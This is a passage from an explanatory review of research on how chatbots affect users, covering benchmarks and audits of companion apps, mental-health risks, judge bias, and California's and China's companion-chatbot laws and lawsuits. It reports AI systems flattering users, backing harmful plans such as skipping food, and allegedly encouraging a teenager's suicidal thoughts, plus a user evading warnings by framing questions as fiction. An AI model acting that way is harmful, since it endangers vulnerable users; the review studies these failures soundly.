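or 53% of the time. If a single good reply is enough to pass, a model that shows the desired behaviour in just 18% of its replies would pass 1 − 0.82^6, or 70% of the time. Real replies are not independent, and the notes on conflicting evidence complicate the rule, but much of the gap could arise in this way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves warn that it does not prove that models find it harder to avoid bad behaviour than to show good behaviour.

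In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. Terra suggested a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, Terra wrote that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the tradeoffs. A reviewer who saw only the last reply would have missed the lapse. Whether the lapse was a harm is debatable, since the user had insisted on a decision.

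Some of the more detailed results are based on very few conversations. The paper reports that models were 26.7 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to offer small steps the user could try alone. But each metric has only 30 conversations per age group, so this is a difference of eight conversations, and the 6.7-point differences also reported are differences of two. Overall, models avoided undesirable behaviour slightly more often with teenagers than with adults. On one benchmark about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every test for undesirable behaviour, and the team says it needs to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

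### Advice that is safe for one person and not another

The ImpactBench judge is given the conversation and the scoring rules, so its only information about the user is what the user chose to mention. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety scores change when the judge has more information about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. An LLM judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person whose profile it was given. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles.

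The answers scored 5 to 6 for people with few vulnerabilities. Scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for people with several vulnerabilities, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by saying more about their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the person to each question and collected new answers. The scores for the most vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. The facts that users said they would mention and those that professionals thought most relevant produced no significant difference in scores, probably because the two lists were so similar.

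Nobody compared this judge with human experts, which is a serious weakness. A judge given details of someone's illness, debts and isolation may mark down any answer, including one that a doctor or financial adviser would have given. Researchers could check this by mixing in answers that experts wrote for that person. If the judge scored those low too, its scores would reflect the profile more than the advice.

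Human experts have found a similar problem in advice to survivors of technology-facilitated abuse, in which a partner uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass someone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues put questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They checked 268 answers against trusted sources and found 86% to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The unsafe share ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, one of the chatbots made for survivors.

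Much of the danger came from what the answers left out. Removing spyware is ordinary security advice, but an abuser who loses access may notice and escalate the abuse. The researchers counted 80 cases in which a model failed to warn that making changes could lead to escalation, and 88 in which it did not advise survivors to avoid alerting the abuser so that they could collect evidence. GPT-4o and Claude made these mistakes even though the researchers had prompted them to put the survivor's safety first, and a security expert who knew nothing about the relationship might have approved many of the same answers.

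Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors whether they could act on the advice, reasoning that only people who had experienced such abuse could judge this. Some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and some worried about escalation.

The study covers single answers from models that companies have since replaced. But a later one, *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), used 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking and found a similar gap between technically useful advice and safe advice. It also compared chatbots with Google Search and Reddit, which were not necessarily safer for survivors. Some search results led to websites that security tools had flagged, and some Reddit threads contained harmful comments.

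### Auditing companion apps and personalised systems

Jennifer Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that test scores obtained through a programming interface do not reliably carry over to the chatbots people use.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the companion chatbot Replika directly. They opened paid accounts, and software typed messages into the app as nine invented users. These included people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and a man from the misogynistic "incel" community. Companion apps can behave differently once they have information about a user, so each invented user had 40 exchanges about ordinary subjects such as family, work and hobbies before the conversations turned to risky situations.

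Of Replika's 1,674 replies in those situations, 15.2% were harmful. About 91% of all its replies supported or mirrored what the persona had said, which was usually fine. But when a persona announced a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. When one persona with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, Replika replied that it would "support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". None of its replies were harmful in the situations written for anxious personas, which included doubts about medication. With the same procedure, 35.7% of Character.ai's replies were harmful.

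GPT-5 did the labelling, and its safety labels matched human ones for 86.8% of 250 replies. If people found harm as rarely as GPT-5 did, a program that called every reply harmless would do almost as well, matching them about 85% of the time.

Forty exchanges are also few compared with the months or years of history that some users have. A chatbot with memory may answer the same question differently for two people, and an auditor with a new account will see neither answer. This could matter a good deal, since information about the user made every model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test more sycophantic. Hannah Cha argues in a 2026 paper that identifying harm in personalised systems requires auditing centred on users and their interactions. For example, volunteers could ask their own chatbots the same questions with memory on and then off. They could keep their histories private and share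 only the two sets of answers.

### Support that feeds a symptom

Replika promised to help someone go without food. The same promise of help would have been harmless if the person had planned to finish an essay. The clinical audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues examined how the same kind of support affects different users, and reported that one bad reply makes the next more likely. *Nature Medicine* published it on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes the design.

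The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. An LLM judge scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental-health risk.

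For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is afraid of contamination asks a chatbot whether they are safe. The chatbot reassures them, and their relief encourages them to ask again. This keeps the checking going, even though each reply is kind and perhaps accurate. The same reassurance would do no harm to someone with a passing worry.

Chatbots behaved most worryingly with users who had psychosis or mania and least worryingly with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Different risks did not always increase or decrease together, and the researchers warn that reducing one could increase another. For example, a chatbot that acts distant to avoid encouraging dependence might seem cold to someone who already feels worthless.

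Scores generally worsened as conversations went on, especially with mania and psychosis, though some conversations recovered. This trend alone does not show that the chatbots drifted, because the simulated user was probing for weaknesses and could become more extreme. The experiment in which the researchers replaced one bad reply is better evidence, because the two versions of the conversation were identical up to that point.

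### Do simulated users behave like people?

Most checks test whether a simulated user is believable. The ImpactBench team's experts rated 81% of 86 sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic. Outside experts were more doubtful about the tests as a whole, and they found that the sample conversations tested the metric adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments.

Juneja and Lomidze had a clinical psychologist review their personas, then gave each persona a standard questionnaire for its condition. All scored in the severe or clinical range. But these questionnaires are well known, and a language model can more easily work out how a depressed person would fill one in than talk like a depressed person over a long conversation.

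Simulated users can also be believable without being typical. Real people lose interest, change the subject, or come back a week later in a different mood, while a simulated user usually keeps pressing the same point. A six-turn conversation is also much shorter than the longest ones in the delusion logs.

Comparing simulations with real conversations would be a stronger check. Researchers could take the opening messages of real users, let a language model continue as the user, and see whether chatbots fail as often and in the same ways as they did with the real users. Frameworks for evaluating simulated users, such as *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), have begun to appear.

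According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as a test once developers use it to train their models. A simulated user is harder to prepare for because it responds to what the chatbot writes. ImpactBench has only part of this advantage, because its metrics and situations are public.

### Blind spots in the judge

GPT-5.6 Luna judged the ImpactBench conversations, including its own, and came second on both measures to GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. In the clinical audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and also had the lowest level of worrying behaviour as a chatbot. These models may be the best of those tested, but a judge might also score replies like its own more highly, and a model playing the user might write messages that it can easily handle as the chatbot.

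Using judges from several companies reduces the problem. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as judges, their risk scores correlated at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so the results are unlikely to reflect one company's quirks. But the judges could still share a fault. For example, preference training can make any company's model sycophantic, so the judges may all be too lenient about flattery.

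Only human assessment can reveal a fault that all the automated judges share. The University of Oxford reports that the audit's automated scores agreed substantially with those of clinicians who assessed the same conversations. For ImpactBench, the judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

The ImpactBench paper does not report how many conversations the 83.3% covers. A majority verdict requires several reviewers, and only 36 conversations had more than one. If the figure comes from those 36, the judge agreed with the experts on 30, and its true agreement rate could be from about 68% to 92%. A sample that small, covering only four metrics, would be too little evidence to validate 809 metrics.

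The experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about learning. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) only 44% of the time when asked whether a chatbot had helped a user learn step by step. The models also scored worst on learning. Some of that low score may therefore reflect an unclear definition of good teaching, which a better judge would not fix.

### From behaviour to effect

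Even a perfect judge would measure only what a chatbot did, not how it affected users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their scores proxies, and say that a chatbot passing a test of support for autonomy does not show that its users become more autonomous.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) checked a simulated test against people's reactions. They measured 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body, in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each model. For 13 of the behaviours, three judges from different companies labelled every reply, and a behaviour counted only if at least two of them found it. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn.

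The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed either many of these behaviours or very few. People saw the chatbot with many as more humanlike, on both direct questions and indirect measures, so the simulated test measures something that real users notice. The two chatbots were very different, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether users would notice the smaller differences between commercial models. It also measured perception, and seeing a chatbot as humanlike is not a harm in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues describe some of the behaviours, such as saying "I", as fairly innocuous.

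Human trials support some of ImpactBench's metrics better than others. The Turkish school experiment supports rewarding a model for guiding a student toward an answer. The evidence for penalising expressions of affection is weaker, since Kirk and colleagues' trial found no detectable effect of warmth on average emotional health. Giving both kinds of metric equal weight would let an uncertain risk affect a benchmark's score as much as a well-supported one.

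Researchers could check the link by running a benchmark on the exact chatbots that people used in a trial. Very different learning scores for the Turkish school's two chatbots would be good evidence for ImpactBench's learning metrics, while similar scores would mean the metrics need revision. ML researchers could do the scoring cheaply, but they would need HCI researchers and psychologists to run the trials.

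The two fields already have places to plan such work. The HEAL workshop (Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models) has brought them together since 2024 at CHI, the main HCI conference. ImpactBench, which grew partly out of a two-day workshop, lets clinicians, teachers and lawyers propose tests without knowing how to build a benchmark. They must name the behaviour, cite evidence that it matters, and give examples of replies that should pass and fail. Also requiring trial evidence of an effect on people, where it exists, would bring the scores closer to what they are meant to measure.

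## California's companion chatbot law and what required safeguards do

Legislators have required safeguards for chatbot users before trials have shown which ones work. On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, remind children to take breaks, and refer suicidal users to crisis services. New York had passed a similar law earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). China's chatbot rules took effect in July 2026.

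### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. A chatbot can qualify without being marketed as a companion, so the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, according to *Adam's Law*, an analysis from the law firm ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The law exempts bots that only do customer service or office work, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

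Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report each year, from 1 July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use.

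If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. During a continuing conversation, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

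The rules for minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer duties.

### The 2026 amendment

Newsom signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It was one of several bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law requires companies to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

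From 1 July 2027, children's accounts will by default have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks.

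The amendment seems to leave a gap in the rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules start six months later. If so, California will not require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027. The crisis protocol and the general AI notice remain in force throughout.

A test of the model alone could check compliance with some of these duties, for example by showing whether a chatbot claims to be conscious. It could not show whether the app's timer works, whether a child notices the reminder, or whether a parent can find the controls. Adam's Law partly addresses this gap by requiring companies to test their safety features with representative samples of children and parents by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that. These tests evaluate the human interaction layer, but they cover only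 whether people can find and use the features, not whether the features protect them.

The law also requires a company to assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. If the company used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other evaluations.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the Character.AI cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16.

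The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. They say that ChatGPT encouraged those thoughts, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also accuse OpenAI of weakening its safeguards, cutting safety testing short, and adding humanlike features that made users attached. According to the complaint, the company's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, but nobody acted.

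OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around its warnings by presenting his questions as fiction. It also said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, and had broken the terms of service.

Some of these claims are compatible. A chatbot could refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still discourage them from talking to their family in other messages. A static test that checked only for referrals would count those 100 replies as successes. The dispute is largely about how the whole exchange affected Adam and who is responsible for it.

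No court had settled that question by late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. By 1 December, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general had also sued the company in October, in separate but coordinated cases, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

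The best-known case against Character.AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at the age of 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot, and that the service did nothing to protect him when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others before any court had decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

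### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

An AI notice helps people who might otherwise take a chatbot for a person, but most users of companion apps already know they are talking to an AI. Character.AI displayed a message above Setzer's chats saying that everything its characters said was made up. He became attached despite seeing it constantly, though one case can't show that such notices never work. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery still influenced people who knew it came from an AI.

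A notice can also make support less comforting. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained people, but that people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written. The label may benefit users with supportive friends by giving them a reason to call one, but users with nobody to call may just feel worse.

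Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in 2026 that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human could fail or do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, and reminding an isolated person that their only confidant is a machine may deepen their distress. Their argument draws on earlier research rather than a trial of the reminders California requires, so it is a reason to test those reminders but does not prove that they hurt people.

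Notices are also poorly suited to countering delusions. Many users in Moore and colleagues' chat logs believed the AI was conscious, and "You are talking to an AI" does not contradict that belief. Adam's Law addresses the belief much more directly by banning chatbots from claiming to be conscious, though only for children.

### Break reminders and time limits

SB 243 gives no reason for setting the reminder at three hours, and few people would see it. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The reminder could still reach people in extreme sessions, who may need it most. But a child who chats for two hours before school and two hours after might never see it.

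Gambling research offers some evidence on whether people obey such messages. In 2014, Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a pop-up that an online casino showed after 1,000 slot machine games in a row. After the casino added the message, about nine times as many players stopped at that point, but they were still only about 1% of those who reached it. People may respond differently to a chatbot, particularly one that makes them feel guilty for leaving.

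The time limits in Adam's Law apply whether or not a child is willing to stop, but children may get around them. In 2019, China limited how long minors could play online games. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among minors alone. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can also switch to another company's chatbot.

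Shorter sessions would not necessarily make children healthier either. The trials of emotional dependence have not established that spending more time with a chatbot causes loneliness, and they mostly studied adults.

### Crisis referrals

The evidence is better for crisis lines than for reminders. In 2007 Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers to US crisis lines became less suicidal during the call. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had already decided to call. A chatbot's referral helps this way only if the user follows it.

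The wording of a referral can affect whether people contact a crisis service. In a 2019 randomised trial on an online peer-support service, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested a message that asked people in crisis what might stop them from contacting a crisis service, then responded to that worry. People who received it were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service than those given a standard referral. SB 243 requires companies to provide a referral but not to find out whether anyone acts on it.

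The annual reports will not fill this gap. A total of 1,000 referrals could mean that 1,000 people saw one each or that ten people saw 100 each. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, that one user would have added more than 100 to the total. A higher total could also mean that more users are in danger, that the software is better at detecting danger, or that it raises more false alarms. The reports would be more useful if they also counted how many people received a referral and how many used the link.

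Adam's Law goes further by requiring a company that determines a child is in imminent danger to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A direct connection saves the child a step in getting help, but the chatbot will not offer it if it fails to detect the danger.

### Age limits

Under Adam's Law, phones and computers must do much of the age checking. A related California law has the operating system collect the user's age at setup and pass apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Companies will need another method for people who reach a chatbot through a web browser. Eichen and Leong report that draft state regulations would allow facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Under the draft regulations, companies could not simply ask users their age.

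Facial age estimation is too imprecise to apply a sharp limit at 18. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the best program it tested on one large set of photographs was wrong by about three years on average. Such a program will often confuse 17-year-olds with 19-year-olds. Companies can set a higher threshold and ask anyone below it for identification, but then more adults have to prove their age.

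Accurate age checks would identify children but would not show whether the protections work. Age limits also do not protect vulnerable adults. Under Adam's Law, a company that verified that Allan Brooks was an adult could still offer him a chatbot that flattered him and claimed to be conscious.

### China's rules

China published draft rules on humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. Like California's law, they deal with the relationship between the user and the product, but they give the government more control over companies and content.

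| | California, from July 2027 | China, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Humanlike services that offer ongoing emotional interaction |
| Children | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | No virtual partners or family members, and parental consent for other such services under 14 |
| Imminent danger | Notify a child's linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
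| Largest fine | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The details about China come from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). California's fines could be far larger than China's in practice, since an intentional violation affecting 1,000 children could cost a company up to $15 million. But Chinese regulators can order a company to stop the service altogether. China also requires companies to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

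The Chinese rules give adults protections that California's do not. They ban excessive pandering that induces emotional dependence, and they require companies to let users leave without trying to keep them talking. They also ban content that offends "socialist core values", so they serve political censorship as well as user safety.

China's draft rules required an AI notice at login and every two hours, or when a user showed signs of overdependence, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). Accounts differ on who must receive the two-hour reminder under the final rules. Latham & Watkins say it is required only for users who show signs of dependence, while Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency, describes it as a reminder for everyone. If it is required only for dependent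 users, a company has to detect dependence before it reminds anyone.

China's AI companion rules have already changed what companies offer. Tencent removed a feature similar to user-created characters in June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their user-created characters by 15 July. Users protested at losing their chat histories, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the newspaper National Business Daily that companies withdrew the features because compliance was expensive and "emotional interaction" was hard to define (Song and Wen, 2026). He added that the rules' effect on users was still unknown.

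### Objections to required safeguards

The shutdowns show that a safety rule can take away support from people who value it. Replika's removal of erotic role-play had already distressed some users, and losing a whole character could be harder. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would effectively ban children from using chatbots. Adam's Law avoids a ban, but its time limits could still interrupt a child who has nobody else to talk to. Its text has no explicit exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis.

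Age checks can put every user's privacy at risk. A company that collects identity documents may be able to connect a person's name to very private conversations, and a breach may expose the documents. Discord, a messaging service, said in 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs collected from about 70,000 users for age checks. The risk depends heavily on the method, since an age bracket sent by the operating system reveals much less than an identity document.

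Parental alerts raise a different privacy problem. A teenager who is afraid of a parent may stop confiding in a chatbot that might notify that parent. Adam's Law allows a company to withhold the alert when sending it could put the child at risk of serious harm, but a company may know too little about the family to judge that risk.

US courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than limits on speech. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI is therefore easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context", which also requires someone to decide how much praise is too much. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on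 pornographic websites. Neither case involved chatbots, and courts have not yet settled how far the Constitution protects what a chatbot writes.

The 2011 ruling shows that weak evidence can be a legal problem as well as a scientific one. The California Senate approved the final version of Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0, though little of the evidence above comes from children using companion chatbots. But waiting for trials could also harm children, because they are using these products now. A crisis referral is easy to provide and probably does little harm, so modest evidence may be enough to justify requiring it. Removing memory or closing a service takes more away from users, so it needs better evidence.

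A project announced in December 2026 will examine the safeguards that lawmakers and companies are adopting for people who use chatbots for emotional support. Jevan Hutson and Emily Tseng of the University of Washington and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University will lead it, combining law, HCI and AI ethics. According to the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026), Google is supporting the project with an unrestricted $100,000 gift. Because Google makes chatbots, it matters whether the researchers are free to publish findings the company may not like.

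Companies could also test the safeguards. SB 243 requires reminders at least every three hours, so a company could legally assign users at random to get one every hour or every three hours. Comparing how long each group kept chatting would show whether the reminders interrupt heavy use. Researchers would need to ask users, with their consent, whether they slept better, saw their friends more, or felt more alone.
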